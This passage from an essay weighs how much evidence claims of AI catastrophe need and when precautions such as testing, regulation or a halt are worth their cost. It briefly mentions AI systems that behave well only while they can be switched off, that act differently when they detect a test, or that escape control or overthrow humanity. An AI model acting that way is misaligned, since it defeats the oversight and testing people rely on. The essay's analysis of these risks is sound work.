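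That is a reason to expect unwanted behaviour, but a forecast of extinction needs more support. Lawfare calls the book's thesis "unproven" because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot answer this criticism by asking for proof of safety, since they say they don't want such proof. They have made a confident forecast and must support it.

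### Karnofsky's wild futures

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky (2021) mainly asks whether humanity will spread through the galaxy. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will cause a productivity explosion this century and soon make this possible. For years he doubted it because it would place people alive today at the start of a new era in the galaxy's history, which seemed too special to be true.

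Karnofsky then considers the alternatives. On a "conservative" view, the technology will take 500 years to arrive, or even 100,000. Either delay is narrower than a pixel on his timeline of the galaxy, which covers billions of years, so people today would still be living at the start of the new era. On a "skeptical" view, expansion will never happen, perhaps because space travel is too hard or because humanity dies out first. He gives such possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 per cent, but thinks it would take "wild" confidence to call them nearly certain.

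Expansion will begin this century, later or never. The probabilities of these three possibilities must add up to 1, so at least one of them is a third or more, and "wild" cannot mean "improbable" for all three. Karnofsky calls the first two wild because they place us at a special time, and the third because he thinks nobody has good grounds for being sure of it. That last objection doesn't apply to someone who thinks expansion will probably never happen but is unsure, which is Karnofsky's own position according to his figures.

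His argument does show that strangeness cannot count against one view if its rivals are strange in the same way. A murder in a locked room is strange whoever did it, so the locked room is not evidence that the butler is innocent. Karnofsky thinks people are in a similar position, because travel across the galaxy seems feasible but the galaxy looks empty. He suspects that intelligent life is extremely rare, and says that signs of it elsewhere would make him doubt his view.

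Karnofsky quotes a passage in which Ann Druyan and Carl Sagan, looking at a photograph of Earth as a tiny dot, mock "the delusion that we have some privileged position in the Universe". He draws the opposite lesson, that the dot might be the origin of a civilisation that fills the galaxy. Druyan and Sagan give a reason to start with a low probability that we are special, and Karnofsky offers the empty galaxy as evidence for raising that probability.

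This argument does little to settle the dispute over AI catastrophe. Much of that dispute is about timing, and the difference between this century and the next 100,000 years is invisible on Karnofsky's chart. The argument also leaves open whether AI will be safe. Karnofsky notes that an AI with its own goals might destroy humanity and then fill the galaxy itself, so a disaster would fit his picture as well as a success would.

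### Startling conclusions from ordinary premises

The post that reversed the saying argues from five "axioms", which it describes as hard to refute. Most people would accept some version of each axiom, but the argument depends on a stronger version.

| Axiom | What most people would accept | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets better, never worse | People keep what they have learned and go on improving AI | AI comes to surpass people in whatever would decide a conflict |
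| Intelligence always helps | Being more capable is usually an advantage | The advantage outweighs everything people have on their side |
| No one knows how to align AI | Nobody can write down human values in full | Nobody finds a good enough method in time |
| Resources are finite | There is only so much land and energy | AI takes so much that people cannot survive |
| AI cannot be stopped | A much cleverer opponent would be hard to stop | Nobody stops it while they still can |

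A commenter on the post raised several of these objections and added that all rational people think their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence. If that made a claim ordinary, no claim would be extraordinary to the people who believe it.

The first axiom is the easiest to strengthen. *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long, because developers can sometimes multiply an AI's computing power by connecting more chips, which nobody can do with a brain. It also predicts that AI will be better than people at some things and worse at others along the way. The Jacobian counterexample is one sign that this has begun.

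A conclusion that depends on several plausible premises can still be doubtful. If each of the five stronger versions has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Yampolskiy quotes the skeptic Michael Shermer making this sort of objection. Shermer says that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and fail if any one contingency fails.

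Proponents answer that disaster could happen in many ways and only one of them has to occur. Suppose a superintelligence, once built, could destroy humanity in ten independent ways, each with a 5 per cent chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. But all ten depend on somebody building it. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, the overall chance of disaster falls to about 8 per cent. Optimists can use the same reasoning, as Baumann does when he says that only one method of control has to work.

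In the 2021 essay "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists", Alex Flint asks readers to accept less. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the essay's premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, companies are competing for profit without coordination, and it is prudent to take precautions. The second premise is the weakest, since past shifts in power have destroyed whole peoples but never threatened all of humanity. Flint concludes only that people should take the risk seriously, which a reader could accept while still rejecting Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast.

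### Predictions from ignorance

A bolder version of the argument tries to derive a startling prediction from very little knowledge. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, tells of an Australian who put his chance of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty, because "either I win or I don't". This man might take "you will lose" as a confident prediction, but it only reflects how many losing combinations there are. Yudkowsky calls this an antiprediction. Similarly, he says that any aliens people meet will have no sense of humour. He thinks this sounds like a specific forecast only because people are used to human minds, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

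He applied the idea to an AI that rapidly improves itself from below human ability to above it. He thought this would probably take either less than a week or more than a century, because the durations in between have no special significance for a computer. His scale runs from the Planck time, the tiny natural unit of time in physics, to the age of the universe, and gives every tenfold increase equal weight. Durations under a week cover about 80 per cent of it, and those between a week and a century only about 6 per cent.

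If every second counts equally instead, durations of less than a week cover about one part in 700 billion of the same range. Ignorance alone does not favour either scale. In a lottery, a machine mixes the balls so that each combination is equally likely, and everyone therefore knows how to divide up the outcomes. Nobody knows of a comparable process that selects minds or speeds of improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that his calculation was a "pretty naive version" of the argument. One commenter objected that he repeatedly showed that a sudden leap was possible and then treated it as inevitable.

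### What a denial commits a skeptic to

Skeptics can answer that someone who doubts AI will kill everyone need not believe that people will control a superintelligence. Perhaps nobody will build one, or perhaps it will take charge and treat people well. Yampolskiy agrees that losing control need not endanger humanity's existence. Extinction and lasting human control could both be improbable, so an argument against one is not automatically an argument for the other.

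"Control" also has several meanings. Yampolskiy gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might stop immediately in the middle of the highway, pull over at the first safe place, or infer that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop. It might even take the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that exercise would help. A skeptic who thinks companies will achieve one of these kinds of control is not committed to thinking they will achieve the others.

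By Truzzi's rule, Lawfare can support its verdict of "unproven" just by pointing out gaps in the evidence, but a skeptic who says catastrophe will not happen needs a very good reason.

Some skeptics make confident forecasts about technology themselves. Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI." Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* says that "history will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich", the biologist who forecast mass famine from overpopulation. Ehrlich's mistake is hardly evidence for either forecast. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* describes a less obvious case, in which someone dismisses a warning as unfalsifiable while implicitly forecasting that the technology will almost certainly be safe.

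Scientific caution does not always prevent confident denials that turn out to be wrong. *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". A reactor first generated electricity in 1951. The post also quotes Wilbur Wright, who in 1901 told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years, and flew two years later. Famous blunders are a biased sample, though, so they don't show that confident denials are usually wrong.

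In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, a skeptic called "Unknown" predicted that a superintelligence built without attention to safety would not end the world. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true. Unknown paid, and the bet is still open. At those stakes, taking the bet made sense if Unknown thought the whole prediction had more than a 1 per cent chance of coming true, so it required much less confidence than the comment expressed.

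Proponents sometimes ask what the debate would look like with the roles reversed. Optimists would publish long arguments that AI will go well, and a scattered group of critics would look for flaws in them and demand testable predictions. Swoboda and colleagues find hardly any scholarly work that systematically develops the skeptics' case, though they name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticize Yudkowsky and Soares, say that Yudkowsky and Soares's side also lacked a standard argument for critics to answer, and that the pair's book comes closest to providing one.

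Reversing the roles shows that optimists should face the same questions, but not that their answers would be equally weak. It also doesn't justify treating doubt as denial. Yampolskiy compares people who deny the risks of AI to those who deny climate change, and says that they reject a scientific consensus. But the consensus he means is largely that of AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they were worried. He does concede that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker, because nobody can test them yet, and that "skepticism" is a fair word for doubts about them.

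### Safety by gradual correction

Skeptics also have a positive case. Yann LeCun, for example, expects engineers to add safeguards as AI gradually improves. A commenter on *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* gave a commercial reason to expect the same, arguing that a product is useless if it ignores its users' wishes, so any AI that sells must already be reasonably well aligned.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, makes a similar point about incentives. If one household robot cooked the family cat because it didn't understand the cat's sentimental value, nobody would buy household robots.

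Customers would notice a missing cat, but they could not punish a fault they had not seen, such as a system that behaves well only while people can still switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the market punishes faults so strictly. Their supplement's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues that some companies that cut corners were not obviously less competitive afterwards, even after paying massive settlements.

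Gradual correction therefore works only if faults appear early and people survive them. Most past technologies met both conditions. If the most capable AI systems do too, the skeptics' expectation is an ordinary one. If not, the record of cars and aircraft is a poor guide to these systems.

### How the description changes the claim

The commenter who criticised the five axioms thought that the campaign group StopAI had found a better way to argue. The group wrote on its homepage that companies are spending billions to build "godlike AI", don't know how they will control it, and admit that humanity might go extinct. The commenter wrote that the danger hardly sounds like an extraordinary claim when described like that. Marc Andreessen's phrase "a conspiracy theory about math and code" makes the same worry sound absurd.

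Optimists can say that engineers will fix the faults in a new product, as they usually do. Proponents can describe the same expectation as the belief that people will permanently control machines that outwit them at everything. For both sides, the ordinary-sounding version claims less. Engineers are more likely to fix many faults than to fix every dangerous one in time. Likewise, it is more probable that companies don't know how to control their creation than that it will kill everyone. Evidence for the weaker claim is not enough to establish the stronger one.

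Sometimes proponents describe a different danger. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that many people dismiss the whole subject because they find a "rogue" superintelligence implausible. He thinks the basic problem is the power a superintelligence would give anybody, including the power to make dangerous technologies. A skeptic might have excellent reasons to reject the rogue scenario and still have no answer to this problem.

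People outside the AI debate also redescribe their claims so that the saying no longer applies. *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025) argues that finding alien technology will probably take decades and billions of dollars, and that after so much effort the discovery would be ordinary. But the spending only improves the chance of detecting aliens if they exist, without making their existence more probable.

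Starting odds also depend on which group of cases someone puts a claim in. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places fears about AI in a long series of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, though it grants that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. Proponents might instead compare superintelligence to the arrival of humans among less intelligent animals, which went badly for many of them. An optimist might compare AI to earlier new machines. AI belongs to all three groups, and each suggests different odds. John Venn found the same difficulty in judging a newspaper by its average accuracy.

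The saying does not show which of these comparisons is right, because it applies only after someone has decided which claim is improbable. To decide that, people have to ask how closely AI resembles the cases in each group. For example, the comparison with earlier machines gains support if each new generation of AI is easier to direct and monitor than the last, and becomes less convincing if each is harder.

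## Does a standard for belief also settle when to take precautions?

People insure their houses against fire without believing their houses will burn down. Many of those who want precautions against AI catastrophe reason the same way. They accept the saying as a rule about what to believe, but add that whether to take a precaution also depends on how much there is to lose. Laplace had separate rules for belief and action, and Sagan wanted governments to cut their nuclear arsenals before anyone could be sure of a nuclear winter.

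### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would certainly avert a loss of 1,000. If p is the probability of the loss without the precaution, the precaution saves more than it costs, on average, when

p × 1,000 > 1, or p > 0.1 per cent

If p is 0.2 per cent, someone who takes the precaution in 1,000 such situations spends 1,000 and avoids about two losses, together worth 2,000. This person can believe each time that the loss would not happen even without the precaution, and will be right about 998 times. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 499 to bring the loss to even odds, but the precaution is worth taking without that evidence.

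Most precautions work only partly. If a precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L, the condition becomes

p > C / (r × L)

The table applies this to a loss of 1,000.

| Cost of the precaution | Share of the risk it removes | Worth taking if the probability of the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 0.1% |
| 1 | One tenth | 1% |
| 20 | All | 2% |
| 20 | One tenth | 20% |

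In the forecasting tournament on AI, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at more than 2 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at less than 0.5 per cent. If extinction is the loss of 1,000, both should take the first precaution, only the expert should take the middle two, and neither should take the last. The two groups could therefore agree to take cheap, effective precautions without agreeing on the probability, but they could not agree to take expensive or unreliable ones.

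### Price's "Big Bang, Low Bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks public debate neglects this principle partly because it has no catchy name. Everyone in science knows the phrase "correlation is not causation", so anyone who forgets it can expect a reminder. Price intends his title to serve as a similar reminder about risk.

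His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals (O-rings) in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals could fail and kill the crew. On the eve of the launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but NASA officials were scornful, and one asked whether they should wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board.

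NASA's management told the Challenger inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Even at the engineers' figure, an ordinary launch would very probably succeed, so someone who delayed a launch only if they believed it would end in disaster would never have delayed an ordinary one.

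Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's idea that good institutions choose which mistakes to risk. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Neither practice depends on what doctors or jurors think is most likely in a particular case.

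When a danger is new and nobody has a record to learn from, Price recommends listening to experts and not holding an unwelcome message against them. He also warns that people with something to lose will attack the motives of those who raise the alarm.

### The *Nature* editorial

Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks", and compared the talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. Price replies that the worried scientists include leading figures such as Stuart Russell, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss them with the certainty that such high stakes require. He calls the dismissal "little short of reckless". He also sees no reason to choose between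 present and future risks, since the same regulators will have to deal with both.

The editorial did make one argument that Price's principle does not address. If talk of extinction makes governments race to build AI and draws attention away from present harms, the talk itself does harm. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the boom in AI investment, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The editors also called only the present risks "actual". This implied that the future risk was not real, a claim that needs support under Truzzi's rule.

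Price concludes that the bar for "setting aside" concerns about existential risk from AI is "exceedingly high". He grants that both sides include major figures, but thinks they should meet different standards of evidence, because wrongly ignoring the danger would be much worse than wrongly worrying about it.

He uses commercial aviation to suggest how high the bar is. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights. He offers that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from "species-threatening AI". Even a risk that small amounts to an average of 800 deaths in a population of eight billion.

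No argument for safety is likely to meet that limit by itself. As the earlier calculation showed, even a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument can leave a risk of one in a million, ten times Price's limit. If the limit were a condition for building advanced AI, it would be nearly impossible for any evidence to satisfy. It is more reasonable as a condition for ignoring the danger, which is how Price mostly uses it. Someone who accepts his conclusion has agreed to take the question seriously, but not to take any particular precaution.

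### Any sufficiently terrible story

One objection is that anybody can invent a disaster terrible enough to meet a low standard for taking precautions. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger threatens to harm a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. However little you believe him, he can raise the number of victims until the expected harm from refusing outweighs the loss of your wallet. Yampolskiy comes close to this reasoning when he writes that even the "tiniest probability" of superintelligence, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", counts against skepticism.

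Infinite stakes make the calculation useless. If any chance of losing something infinitely valuable justifies a precaution, it also justifies the opposite precaution, since there is always some chance that the first one will cause the loss. For example, someone could argue that refusing to build a superintelligence would leave humanity unable to deflect an asteroid. When the stakes are finite, Laplace's reply to the promise of infinite happiness also applies to the mugger, whose threat becomes less credible as it grows because he can enlarge it without effort.

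Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, but he answers that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The tournament's forecasts support his second point, since even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is thousands of times his aviation limit.

A low bar for investigating a danger also need not prolong unfounded fears. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, was switched on in 2008, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. *Anyone who thinks the Large Hadron Collider will destroy the world* quotes the physicist Brian Cox calling this "conspiracy theory rubbish". A better answer than ridicule was that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with even more energy for billions of years without destroying it. The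 stakes justified examining the fear, and this evidence was enough to reject it. Nobody has found comparable evidence about superintelligence, because it has not been occurring in nature.

### Invented probabilities

Another objection is that a probability made up for the calculation is not evidence. Price replies that engineers had no large statistical trials of the shuttle either, and that risk estimates often have to come from expert judgement. He argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with whatever estimates they have.

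This is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore the danger until they have a reliable estimate of its probability. Refusing the precaution that costs 1 makes sense only if that probability is below 0.1 per cent, so anyone who refuses it is also relying on an estimate. NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was no better founded than the engineers' 1 in 100, and two shuttles were lost in 135 missions.

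But the objection is right about belief. Writing "5 per cent" into a formula does not make a catastrophe more likely, and a precise result can hide how rough the inputs were. It is safer to work out the threshold first and then ask whether there is good reason to think the probability is above or below it. If reasonable estimates fall on both sides, the calculation has not settled whether to take the precaution, and the money may be best spent on finding out more.

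### Dangerous precautions

Precautions can also do harm. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned about the technology's dangers for years, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and that people would lose great benefits in medicine and science. Yampolskiy, who is far more pessimistic, writes that a safe superintelligence might solve humanity's other existential problems, so a delay could leave people exposed to them for longer.

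Suppose a pause would cut the risk from careful companies from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but raise the risk from a careless rival from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. The total risk would rise from about 3 per cent to about 4 per cent. Price's principle cannot decide such a case, because both options could end in catastrophe and the bar is low for both. The choice depends on which option makes catastrophe less likely, and judging that takes evidence about rivals as well as about AI.

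The objection is much weaker against precautions such as testing models, reporting accidents and studying how systems fail. These cost money and may slow a company down, but they are unlikely to cause a disaster themselves. Amodei accordingly rejects a general pause but wants development to go slowly enough for people to manage the danger.

### Must developers show that their systems are safe?

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on developers, "just like with any other product or service". He wants them to show that their AI will be safe whatever its capability, whatever it learns, and however long people use it. He admits this is a very high standard and compares it to proving that a pit bull is safe with everyone.

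Most products do not have to meet anything like it. Yampolskiy himself notes that software companies make users click "Agree" to terms that disclaim responsibility for faults. Medicines are a better comparison, because in most countries a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed its evidence. The company has to pay for trials, which usually start with a few volunteers before moving to larger groups. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, so the burden of proof is on the maker.

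Drug regulators set a more modest standard of evidence than Yampolskiy's. The maker has to show that the drug's benefits outweigh its harms for a particular illness at a particular dose. Regulators accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill. They also know that trials can miss rare reactions. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, since a trial of that size would miss such a reaction about 5 per cent of the time. Doctors therefore keep reporting problems after the drug is on sale.

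*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that the evidence required for a safety claim should become stricter as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. This closely resembles the saying, with severity in place of improbability. The paper cites aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that long, so engineers must rely heavily on analysing the design. The paper sets no figure for AI, which lacks aviation's accident records and well-understood ways of failing. It also says that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system completely safe, but that clinical trials improve medicine without achieving certainty.

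AI differs from medicines in ways that make the developer's task harder. A general-purpose model has no single use or dose, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop a trial, whereas an AI system that escaped control could harm everyone, possibly before the company had sold it. These differences are reasons to start checking earlier than regulators do with drugs, but they don't make it possible to prove that a system is safe in every circumstance.

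Outside checks, a basic part of approving a drug, are also scarce in AI alignment research. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, the same paper found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though ten papers are too few to give a reliable rate.

### Amodei's proposal and "regulatory capture"

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation for the companies that build the most advanced models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the details:

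- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public".
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of employees.
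- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) put the wait at 60 to 90 days in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, but Amodei told readers not to trust companies to regulate themselves, because a single defector could endanger the public.

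The proposal is less strict than the rule for medicines. Testing would be compulsory, but the government would apparently have to find an unacceptable risk to block a model, whereas a drug cannot be sold until the regulator approves it. OpenAI's leaders went further on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

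David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A $10 million assessment, for example, would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.1 per cent of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $10 million in revenue all of it.

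This objection is about what the precaution costs and who pays. It could be correct even if the danger is large, and lawmakers could address much of it by exempting small models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about some small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. Sacks also doubts the danger. In September he told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

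Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on official approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). A strict version of product liability takes effect in the European Union on 9 December 2026. Under liability, a company pays for harm after it happens, so nobody has to estimate the probability in advance. That works well for common harms that companies can afford to pay for. It gives much less protection against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, and none against one that leaves nobody to sue.

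Critics of the industry suspect Amodei's motives for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. As Price says of people who raise alarms, an interested party can still be right about a danger, so Amodei's interest is a better reason for having somebody else write the rules than for dismissing his warning.

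### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a California court for a much stronger precaution, an order to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They say the companies have broken the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. In their complaint, they object that no other industry is allowed to treat its unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all", as inevitable.

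The plaintiffs cite past cyberattacks by AI systems, along with the companies' own warnings. Amodei, for instance, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". If a civil claimant had to show that catastrophe was more likely than not, that estimate would not be enough even if the court accepted it. But a claimant can instead try to show that a company is more likely than not creating a serious danger. A driver who runs a red light is driving dangerously even if a crash is unlikely. The cyberattacks may matter more in court than the forecasts, because the plaintiffs can prove them with ordinary evidence.

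Johnson (2022), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, explains why dangerous research is especially hard for judges. In other fields, law and regulation can work to reduce uncertainty, but an experiment deliberately goes beyond existing knowledge. Training an AI model more capable than any before it is somewhat similar.

A halt would also be much harder to justify than Amodei's assessments. It would give up any benefits of the new models, and it might remove only part of the risk, because an order against five companies would not bind their competitors abroad. In the formula, C is larger and r is smaller, and both changes raise the probability needed to justify the precaution. A judge who took the 1 in 4 estimate seriously could still refuse to halt development while thinking that compulsory outside testing was long overdue.
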